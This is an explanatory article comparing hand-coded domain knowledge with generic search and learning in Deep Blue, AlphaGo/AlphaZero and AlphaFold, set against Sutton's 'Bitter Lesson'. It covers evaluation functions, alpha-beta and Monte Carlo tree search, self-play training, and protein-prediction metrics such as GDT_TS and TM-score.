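# Hand-built domain structure and generic scaling in superhuman chess, Go and protein-structure systems

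## What is being compared, and what does the bitter lesson claim?

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and AlphaFold are computer systems that each do one kind of task better than people or earlier methods could. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of every other entrant in the field's blind test.

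The systems differ in how much their designers built in by hand. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge supplied by people. AlphaZero started from the rules of each game and little else. AlphaFold 2 learned from data, but its designers shaped the network around the geometry of proteins. Artificial intelligence researchers have long argued about whether such hand-built structure is worthwhile. The computer scientist Richard Sutton took the best-known position in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), where he claimed that general methods which exploit growing computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin.

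### Where designers put what they know

Domain structure is task-specific knowledge that designers build into a system. It can enter at several points. Of the six examples below, three come from board games and three from AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | A chess program contains the way a knight moves, so it never has to discover it. |
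| Input features | AlphaFold 2 receives the protein's own sequence plus related sequences from other organisms, lined up position by position. |
| Network layers | AlphaFold 2 revises what it holds about two amino acids by way of a third, because the distances among three points have to fit together as a triangle. |
| Training targets | Late in its training, AlphaFold 2 incurs a penalty for bond geometry that chemistry rules out. |
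| Search heuristics | A chess program looks further ahead along captures and checks than along quiet moves. |
| Choice of data | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, began its training on recorded games between people. |

A claim that a program learned a game "from scratch" usually concerns the data and the heuristics. It seldom concerns the rules.

A network with no built-in knowledge of chess or chemistry still has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others before it has seen any data. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) explains this by comparing two kinds of network. A convolutional network computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the input, which suits photographs because the pixels that make up an edge lie side by side. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to let every element of the input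 draw information from every other. It starts out treating near and far elements as equally important, and learns during training which distances matter. Amino acids far apart along a protein chain often end up close together once the chain folds, so convolution was probably a poor fit for proteins, although almost every prediction method before AlphaFold 2 used it.

Convolution and attention contain no facts about proteins, but an inductive bias becomes domain structure when designers choose or reshape it for one task. The boundary is blurry. Jumper and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2's "physical and geometric inductive bias" with letting it learn far more efficiently from a limited number of known structures.

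### Method, architecture and system

People call three different things "general", and conflating them causes much confusion. A generic method is a learning or search procedure that works on many tasks with little change, such as learning a game by playing against oneself. A generic architecture is a network design that accepts many kinds of data, such as the transformer. A many-task system is a single trained model that can do different tasks, such as translation and programming, without retraining.

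Hand-written knowledge could disappear from the methods altogether while the systems stayed as narrow as before, because a system's range depends on its training data and on the form of its inputs and outputs. For example, a transformer can be trained only on protein sequences, by hiding parts of its input and having it predict what is missing. The method is standard for text, and the architecture is also generic, with an attention mechanism that came out of research on machine translation. The trained model can fill in missing amino acids but cannot translate French. Bouatta and colleagues cite several such models.

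### Sutton's argument

Sutton's short essay argues from history. He observes that researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying, but in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which is to scale up computation by search and learning. The lesson is bitter because most of the field did not want that approach to win.

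He draws the pattern from four fields. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with self-play added. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, deep networks have replaced the detectors for edges and other features that researchers once designed by hand.

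Sutton attributes this to the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers typically plan a project as though the available computing power will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to get better results. But over a period slightly longer than the project, massively more computation becomes available, and the programs that can use it outperform the rest. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, partly because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and partly because people become committed to the approach they have invested in. Human knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use extra computation.

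Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that scale without an obvious limit. With a faster computer, a search program can examine more possible continuations, and a learning program can train a larger model on more examples. The learning program can also generate those examples through self-play.

He therefore advises builders to stop hand-coding their beliefs about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because the world's complexity is endless and no one will finish describing it. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find such structure.

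The bitter lesson is a claim about the long run, which makes it hard to test. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a hand-built system that leads the field in a given year is no counterexample. A counterexample would have to keep its lead while computation kept growing, and he does not say for how long. He advises against building in knowledge, but the vision networks he cites as successes still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries that their designers chose to build in. Since all of the essay's examples have some built-in structure, the disagreement is over how much to keep and what kind.

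Deep Blue shows why it is difficult to classify a system as generic or hand-built. Sutton counts its 1997 win as a victory for general search, and recalls researchers who favored human chess knowledge complaining that "brute force" was not how people played. Others cite Deep Blue as the model of a hand-tuned system, because people supplied the chess knowledge in its evaluation function, which scores positions. Both descriptions can be right, because Deep Blue needed both search, which is a generic method, and rules for scoring chess positions, which are domain structure. It relied less on chess knowledge than the programs Sutton contrasts it with, but far more than AlphaZero did.

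### How games measure strength

Most comparisons between game programs use Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. The expected score per game of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Suppose A has 2,900 points and B has 2,700. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games A should collect about 76 points, which it could do with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A lead of 400 points raises the expected score to 0.91.

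Ratings compare players only within the pool they play in. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, the highest any person has reached in classical chess, comes from games against other people. A program rated on matches against other programs is on a different scale, even if the numbers look alike.

### What it means to predict a protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once they are linked. The chain has to fold into a specific shape before it can do its work in the cell, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). A protein structure describes that shape by giving the position of each atom. Researchers determined the first structures in the 1950s by X-ray crystallography, and the biochemist Christian Anfinsen later asserted that each amino-acid sequence adopts a specific structure. *AlphaFold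 two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) traces the prediction problem to that assertion. If the sequence determines the shape, it should be possible to compute the shape from the sequence.

A structure predictor takes a protein's sequence and produces coordinates. It does not have to imitate the physical process of folding, and Bouatta and colleagues stress that a good predictor may explain nothing about folding. They liken such a predictor to a powerful new experimental technique.

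Protein structure prediction resembles Go in two ways that explain why a laboratory known for games would take it up: both problems have a vast number of possibilities and a clear score to optimise. Go has around 10^170 attainable positions, against about 10^47 for chess, and a protein chain has in theory more possible shapes than Go has positions. The two problems are less alike in their data. A Go program can generate as many games as its computers have time for, whereas protein structures come from experiments, and in 2021 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of them, held only about 175,000 entries. Cheaper computing does not by itself produce more experimental structures, so the mechanism in Sutton's essay is weaker for proteins than for games, at least as long as a system learns mainly from those structures.

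The field tests its methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Experimental laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved or are about to solve but have not published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. Prediction groups typically have three weeks to submit models, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round drew 110 research groups and used 101 experimental targets.

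CASP's main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), often shortened to GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the positions of the alpha carbons, the one carbon atom in each residue that marks the path of the chain. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.) If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 83.75. As a rule of thumb from Bouatta and colleagues, a score of 70 means that the overall arrangement of the chain is right, 90 that the atomic details are right too, and above 95 that the prediction is as accurate as an experiment. On targets with no detectable relative among known structures, the best median score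 was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

GDT_TS depends somewhat on the length of the protein, which makes scores for short and long chains hard to compare. The TM-score, or template modelling score, corrects for this:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i/d_0)²)

Here L is the number of residues in the target, d_i is the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i, and d_0 is a distance scale that grows with L. The sum runs over the residues that the two structures share, and the score is the maximum over all ways of superimposing them. A residue placed exactly right contributes 1 to the sum, one that is off by d_0 contributes one half, and a badly misplaced one contributes almost nothing, so a single misplaced loop cannot greatly lower the score of a good model. The score lies between 0 and 1. The review *Recent Progress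 of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives 0.5 as the threshold above which two structures have the same fold. Unrelated proteins picked at random usually score below about 0.2.

### What "superhuman" means in each field

In chess and Go, "superhuman" means that the program beats the best human players. The rules decide who won, so human skill does not limit how strong a program can become or how well anyone can measure its strength.

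For protein structure, the comparison is with laboratory work rather than a human champion. Determining a single structure in the laboratory can take months to years. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 needs about one minute on a graphics processor to produce one model of a 384-residue protein, plus time on ordinary processors to search for related sequences. Minutes of computation can therefore replace months of laboratory work, provided the prediction is good enough to use.

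Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no gain in the accuracy of single-protein predictions between 2022 and 2024. They think this is because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. Experimental error limits measured accuracy because assessors score predictions against experimental structures, although computed models now sometimes help experimenters correct small errors in those structures. Predictions have not reached this limit for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. In 2024, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known.

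CASP has also included something closer to a contest between people and machines. For much of its history, groups that let experts intervene in the predictions did better than fully automatic servers, but in 2024 a server scored higher on individual proteins than any other single entrant.

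## How much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was written by hand?

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that their IBM team created or tuned by hand the "large majority of the features and weights" that the machine used to score positions, and they list only two exceptions. The search that used these scores was a standard method, but the team ran it on chips that could only play chess.

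Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 the students' machine, Deep Thought, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Some of the team then moved to IBM. Their 1996 machine lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2, and the rebuilt 1997 version beat him by 3.5 to 2.5.

### How the machine searched

The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million over the longer searches of the match. The speed was about 100 million in positions full of threats and close to 200 million in quiet ones.

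A chess program cannot follow every possible game to its end, so it uses minimax search to look ahead a set number of plies (a ply is one move by one player). It generates its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and so on to that depth. The evaluation function scores each final position from the program's side, and the program works backwards from those scores. A position takes the highest score among its successors if the program is to move and the lowest if the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program.

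Alpha-beta search finds the same move with much less work. Suppose the program has established that move A guarantees a score of at least +30. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to move B wins a queen, for a score of −900. It can skip the other replies to B, because none of them could raise B's score above −900, which is already worse than A's.

A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work of plain minimax by about 38. Alpha-beta reduces that factor to about six (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*). Six is roughly the square root of 38, so alpha-beta can search about twice as deep for the same effort. This reduction depends on trying good moves first, so Deep Blue's chips generated captures before other moves, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

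Alpha-beta works for many two-player games, but the team added rules that make sense only in chess. A program that stops searching just after it has taken a knight will miss the recapture. Each chip therefore searched captures and certain checks past the normal depth until the position was calm, a technique called quiescence search. The software also searched deeper along forcing lines, where a player has only one or a few good replies. Each forcing move added a fraction of a ply in credit, and the search was extended once enough credit had built up. A three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies on ordinary lines and about 40 on forcing lines. In the team's experiments, these extensions typically reduced the depth on ordinary lines by two plies.

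Deep Blue also had stored knowledge of openings and endgames. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Where the book ran out, an "extended book" gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had favoured in a database of 700,000 games. Endgame tables recorded, for every position with five or fewer pieces, whether the side to move was losing. In the 1997 match, none of the openings prepared specially for Kasparov came up, and only one game approached an endgame that called for the tables.

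### Eight thousand features

Most of the hand-written knowledge was in the evaluation function, which was essentially a weighted sum:

E(P) = w_1 f_1(P) + w_2 f_2(P) + … + w_n f_n(P)

Here P is a position, each f measures one feature of it, and each w is that feature's weight, or value. The 1996 chip recognised around 6,400 features and the 1997 chip over 8,000. The simplest was a particular piece on a particular square. More complex ones covered king safety, pinned and trapped pieces, and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn left to stop them).

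The count exaggerates the number of separate chess ideas. For rooks, the chip examined each file, or column of the board, and asked five questions:

- Is there an enemy pawn on the file? (2 answers)
- How well is the rook's path blocked or guarded? (4)
- Is there a friendly pawn on the file? (2)
- How many rooks stand there, not counting any behind their own pawns? (3)
- How close is the file to the centre? (4)

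The possible answers form 192 combinations for each colour, and each combination had its own table entry. Campbell and colleagues sort the whole evaluation function into 38 groups of features, up from 32 in 1996.

The chip's circuits fixed which features it could detect, but the team could change the weights through software, and did so between games in 1997. Before each search, a sub-program set the weights to suit the position on the board. It related groups of similar values to one another, since nobody could manage 8,000 numbers separately. Some values also changed during a search, such as king safety, which counted for less as pieces left the board.

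In an ordinary program, every added feature takes time to compute and so reduces the depth of the search. This fits Sutton's view that human knowledge hinders computation. Deep Blue's chip largely removed this conflict because its evaluation took a fixed time however elaborate the features were, though each new feature required chip area and design work. Deep Thought 2, an earlier IBM prototype, still faced the conflict because its hardware could not recognise "bishops of opposite color", a pattern that makes a draw much more likely. The team added this knowledge in software, which slowed the machine down and caused search errors, because they judged that the benefit outweighed these problems.

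Benjamin's main contribution was to find what the evaluation function lacked. Before the 1996 match he had beaten a smaller version of the machine 2–0, which helped convince the team that he would make a good consultant. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* article, describes how he played position after position against the computer and filled notebooks with its weaknesses. Joe Hoane then turned these notes into code. For example, when a pawn exchange would open a file for a rook, the machine always made the exchange too early, because it awarded no points for the rook's placement until the file was open. Benjamin wanted it to award those points beforehand.

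Campbell and colleagues describe a rule in Deep Blue that gave a rook about half the value of one on an unblocked file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. They say the rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

### How one weight changes a move

To see the effect of such a rule, suppose White is a pawn ahead and can either exchange pawns at once, which opens a file for the rook, or first move a knight to a better square. The weights in this example are invented and given in hundredths of a pawn, and the program looks only one ply ahead.

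| Feature | Weight | After the exchange | After the knight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns ahead | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Rooks on an open file | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Rooks behind a pawn that can capture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra squares controlled | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| **Score** | | **152** | **140** |

The exchange scores 100 + 40 + 0 + 12 = 152 and the knight move scores 100 + 0 + 0 + 40 = 140, so the program chooses the exchange. If the third weight is raised from 0 to 20, half the value of an open file, the exchange still scores 152 but the knight move scores 160, so the program plays the knight move instead.

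Any weight above 12 reverses the choice. A weight that is much too high would make the program delay exchanges it should make, and such errors are hard to find by eye when thousands of weights interact.

### What the computer tuned for itself

Deep Thought had relied more on automatic tuning than Deep Blue did. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, which the team fitted to some 900 games between strong players. For a few difficult parameters they used hill climbing: change one value, count how many of the masters' moves the program now chooses, and keep going in the same direction while the count rises. This was far too slow for the whole set, so team member Andreas Nowatzyk used least squares, which finds the weights that minimise

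error = Σ (O(P_j) − E(P_j))²

where O(P_j) is the true value of position j and the sum runs over all the positions. Because E is a weighted sum, the problem reduces to one linear equation for each weight, and a computer can solve all the equations together.

Nobody knows the true value of a chess position, so Nowatzyk instead assumed that the position after a winning grandmaster's move should score higher than the positions after the moves the grandmaster had rejected. His program adjusted its current scores in favour of the grandmaster's choice, solved for new weights and repeated the process.

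Ablett's *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* reproduces notes in which Nowatzyk recalls that matching more grandmaster moves was not the same as playing better. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, but agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. He also thought that the collection, which he put at 868 games, was too small for so many parameters. Still, the fit reproduced some known chess principles that nobody had written into the function.

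Hsu and colleagues judged the automatically tuned function to be no worse than the hand-tuned ones in leading academic programs, but worse than those in the best commercial machines. The developers of the checkers program Chinook tried the same approach in 1990 but could not match their own hand-tuning, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* page.

People still had to choose the features whose weights were fitted. In the discussion under Ablett's post, the programmer Antonio Torrecillas describes refitting Deep Thought's function in 2024 on 945,000 games. In test matches, the new weights did no better than the old ones, within the margin of error. The test was informal, but it suggests that the features limited this function more than the shortage of games did.

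The Deep Blue team used automatic analysis in two places. One tool identified features whose weights did not settle, which suggested that they needed more context. The engineers then redesigned several by hand. The other tool compared the machine's choices with those of experts to tune the weights for pawn shelter, the pawns that protect a king. This comparison showed that the hand-set weights were systematically too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that play improved.

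### Search or knowledge?

In 1990 Deep Blue's builders would mostly have shared Sutton's confidence in "massive, deep search". Programs of the 1970s had gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply, and Hsu and colleagues expected this to continue. They planned a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, over a thousand times as many as Deep Thought, and forecast that it would play at a 3400 level, about 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. They thought speed alone would make it a serious challenger. Kasparov replied that the best players would prepare for a machine's special weaknesses.

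The team later adopted a view close to Kasparov's. "Chip speed is secondary", Hsu wrote on a slide in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, where he aimed to encode every evaluation term found in chess books and add new terms for every known computer weakness. He still considered speed necessary. But Deep Thought had performed at grandmaster level only in tournaments, where it met each opponent briefly. In a match, a strong player has time to learn the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov did so against Deep Blue in 1996, winning the last two games after the score was level through the first four.

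The old forecast can be checked roughly against the result. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, a thousandfold speedup adds nearly four plies, or about 800 points, which is how the forecast gets from Deep Thought's rating of 2600 to 3400. Deep Blue averaged about an eighth of the planned speed in the match, which by the same arithmetic gives nearly three extra plies and a rating of about 3170. Hsu estimates its actual performance against Kasparov at about 2875, though he warns that six games are too few to take the number seriously.

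There is better evidence that the 200-point rule does not hold at greater depths. The computer scientist Ernst Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The benefit of an extra ply shrank as the search got deeper.

The most direct test of the chip's chess knowledge came partly by accident. In early 1997 a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed cut a single chip to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, so it searched about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Hsu concluded, with about 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs. That is about right, because a program with a lead of exactly 200 points would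 win ten games in a row only about 6 per cent of the time, assuming no draws.

The richer evaluation function is the obvious candidate to explain those wins, since the number of positions searched cannot. But the chip's search rules may also have differed from its opponents', and it did far more computation on each position. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position. He also cautions that the chip kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the commercial programs, so the margin is weak evidence of its strength against people.

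Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, drew a similar conclusion from the match itself. He ran the positions through Fritz, on a computer about 1,000 times less powerful than Deep Blue. Fritz found 80 per cent of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so and most of the rest after six to eight hours. It never found a handful, perhaps 1 per cent. "It's the programming", Friedel said, and not the 200 million positions a second. But greater search depth might also explain the missing moves, because eight hours is only 160 times as long as the three minutes that Deep Blue typically had, so Fritz had still done much less searching.

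The two matches against Kasparov cannot settle the question either, because the team more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function between the 1996 and 1997 matches. The engineers considered the search good enough after 1996 and spent the vast majority of their time on evaluation, which shows that they expected the improvement to come from there. Testing a full-speed Deep Blue with a crude evaluation function would have helped separate the effect of evaluation from that of search speed, but the complete 1997 machine played only the six games of the match.

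In a reply to Sutton, Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. The evidence supports him, and Campbell and colleagues also say that no single factor explains the win. Even the search was less general than Sutton suggests. Much of its speed came from a chip whose move generator had one cell for each square of the chessboard and wiring that followed the moves of the pieces.

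## How did AlphaZero learn chess and Go, and what was it still given?

AlphaZero scores chess positions with a neural network instead of hand-designed features like the 8,000 in Deep Blue. The network began with random settings and improved over 44 million games that the program played against itself. After nine hours of training on thousands of processors, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the hand-tuned program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. People still gave it the exact rules of chess and chose the form of its inputs, outputs and network. DeepMind developed this design in stages, starting from a Go program that relied heavily on human knowledge.

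### AlphaGo's human teachers

The methods that had worked in chess did not work as well in Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, attribute this to the enormous number of possible games and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves.

According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), the first large advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. Minimax considers every move, in case one that looks harmless leads to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples one line of play at a time from the current position, returning most often to the moves that have done best so far. Early versions scored a position using rollouts, in which they finished the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counted the wins. Monte Carlo tree search worked much better than minimax in Go, but programs then stalled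 for years at the level of a strong amateur.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, which narrowed the search to plausible moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves and then refined it through self-play. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo combined its estimate with the results of rollouts. The networks' inputs included some hand-designed Go features. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

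### What AlphaGo Zero dropped

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned without human games, starting from random play. Its input contained only the current board position, the previous seven, and whose turn it was. It did not use rollouts. DeepMind even left out the rule that had stopped all earlier Go programs from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

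AlphaGo Zero also had one network where AlphaGo had two. AlphaZero later kept this network design and almost all of the training algorithm.

### How the search chooses a move

The network takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

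The search builds a tree of positions through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. At every step it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through that move. P(s,a) is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

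Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position with three legal moves, and c is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the second term is 10 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 69 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 29 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.67 | **0.47** |

Move A has the best average, but the search tries C next because C has had only two visits. If this leads to a new position that the network scores at −0.5 for the player choosing the move, C's average falls to −0.30, its second term falls to 0.50, and its total drops to 0.20. The next simulation then goes to A. If the network had scored the new position well for that player, C's average would have risen and the search would have returned to it sooner.

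After the simulations, the search converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If moves A, B and C end with 600, 180 and 20 visits, π is 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. In training, it can instead choose moves in proportion to their visits, so that the games vary. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the tree, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave very low probabilities.

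### From self-play to a better network

For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave v = 0.3 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.49. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. In the example above, the network gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the search gave 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, so this term is 0.83. It would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term penalises large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorising its examples.

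The search probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network's initial move probabilities do, because the search evaluates hundreds of later positions. Training the network on the search probabilities improves its own, so the next search examines better lines and produces still better targets. At the start, the network's outputs are random, and the only reliable information comes from finished games, where the rules determine the winner.

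Even a fully trained network plays much worse without search. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the complete program at 5,185 points and its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, at 3,055. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

### Did dropping the human games help?

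AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

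That score is weaker evidence about the value of human knowledge than it seems, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo's plain convolutional layers to a residual network, a deeper design from image recognition, added over 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Both changes are generic improvements, unrelated to whether the games came from people. For comparison, the final AlphaGo Zero, after a longer training run, was rated about 1,450 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol.

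A fairer test used the same network and changed only the source of the training data. DeepMind trained one copy to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server used mostly by amateurs. This copy was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54 per cent right against 49 per cent for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitating human moves was evidently not the best way to win, at least when most of them came from amateurs.

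AlphaGo Master took a third approach that this comparison leaves out. It started from human games and then continued with self-play, using the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but keeping the hand-made features and rollouts. DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero again for 40 days, with a network twice as deep and 29 million games. This version beat Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 wins in 100 expected from their ratings.

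Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the new program's strength to its no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This seems to overstate the constraint, since Master had started from human games and still beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The 89–11 result suggests that something Master took from humans was by then doing more harm than good, but the match does not show whether it was the games, the features or the rollouts.

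### One algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still used the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one, so every position has eight equivalent forms. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and also rotated or reflected positions at random during its search. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

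AlphaZero dropped this trick for all three of its games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaGo Zero had estimated only the chance of winning, because Go has no draws under the scoring that DeepMind used. Chess has many draws, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but it used the same settings for all of AlphaZero's games, apart from the amount of exploration noise.

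AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each game, using 4,096 positions per step, and ran 800 simulations for each move of self-play. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
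| Time to pass the reference program | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |

AlphaZero was compared with Stockfish in chess, elmo in shogi and, in Go, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Its training was short but used a lot of computation. The nine-hour chess run on 5,000 chips used 45,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about five years on a single chip, and produced about 1,360 games per second. Each game had a separate network, so the chess network cannot play Go.

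In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. It did at least as well without built-in knowledge of symmetry, but it had also played about four times as many games in training. It used half as many simulations per move, so its self-play took very roughly twice as much search in total. Sutton recommends this kind of exchange, in which more computation makes up for a fact that people could easily have supplied. Other researchers had much less computation available, and KataGo, a later Go program, put some knowledge of the game back in.

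### The matches against Stockfish

In the first chess match, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at one minute a move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The result appeared in a preprint, a paper released before peer review, and many followers of computer chess objected to the conditions. According to chess24, they complained that Stockfish had too little hash memory, which a chess program uses to store positions it has already analysed, and that it ran on an unusual number of processor cores. They also complained that the fixed minute a move prevented Stockfish from saving time on easy moves to spend on hard ones.

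DeepMind reran the match under better conditions for the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which *Science* published in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports the new result, and ChessBase and the Chessprogramming wiki give the remaining details of Stockfish's settings.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
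|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a player, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's endgame tables | none reported | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

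AlphaZero's margin narrowed between the two matches, although ChessBase calls the results roughly the same. Its score fell from 64 per cent of the points to 57 per cent, which by the Elo formula means its lead fell from about 100 rating points to about 50. The fairer settings may explain part of the change, and so may the longer thinking time, since strong players with more time tend to make fewer losing mistakes. With 155 wins and 6 losses, AlphaZero was still almost certainly the stronger program under those conditions.

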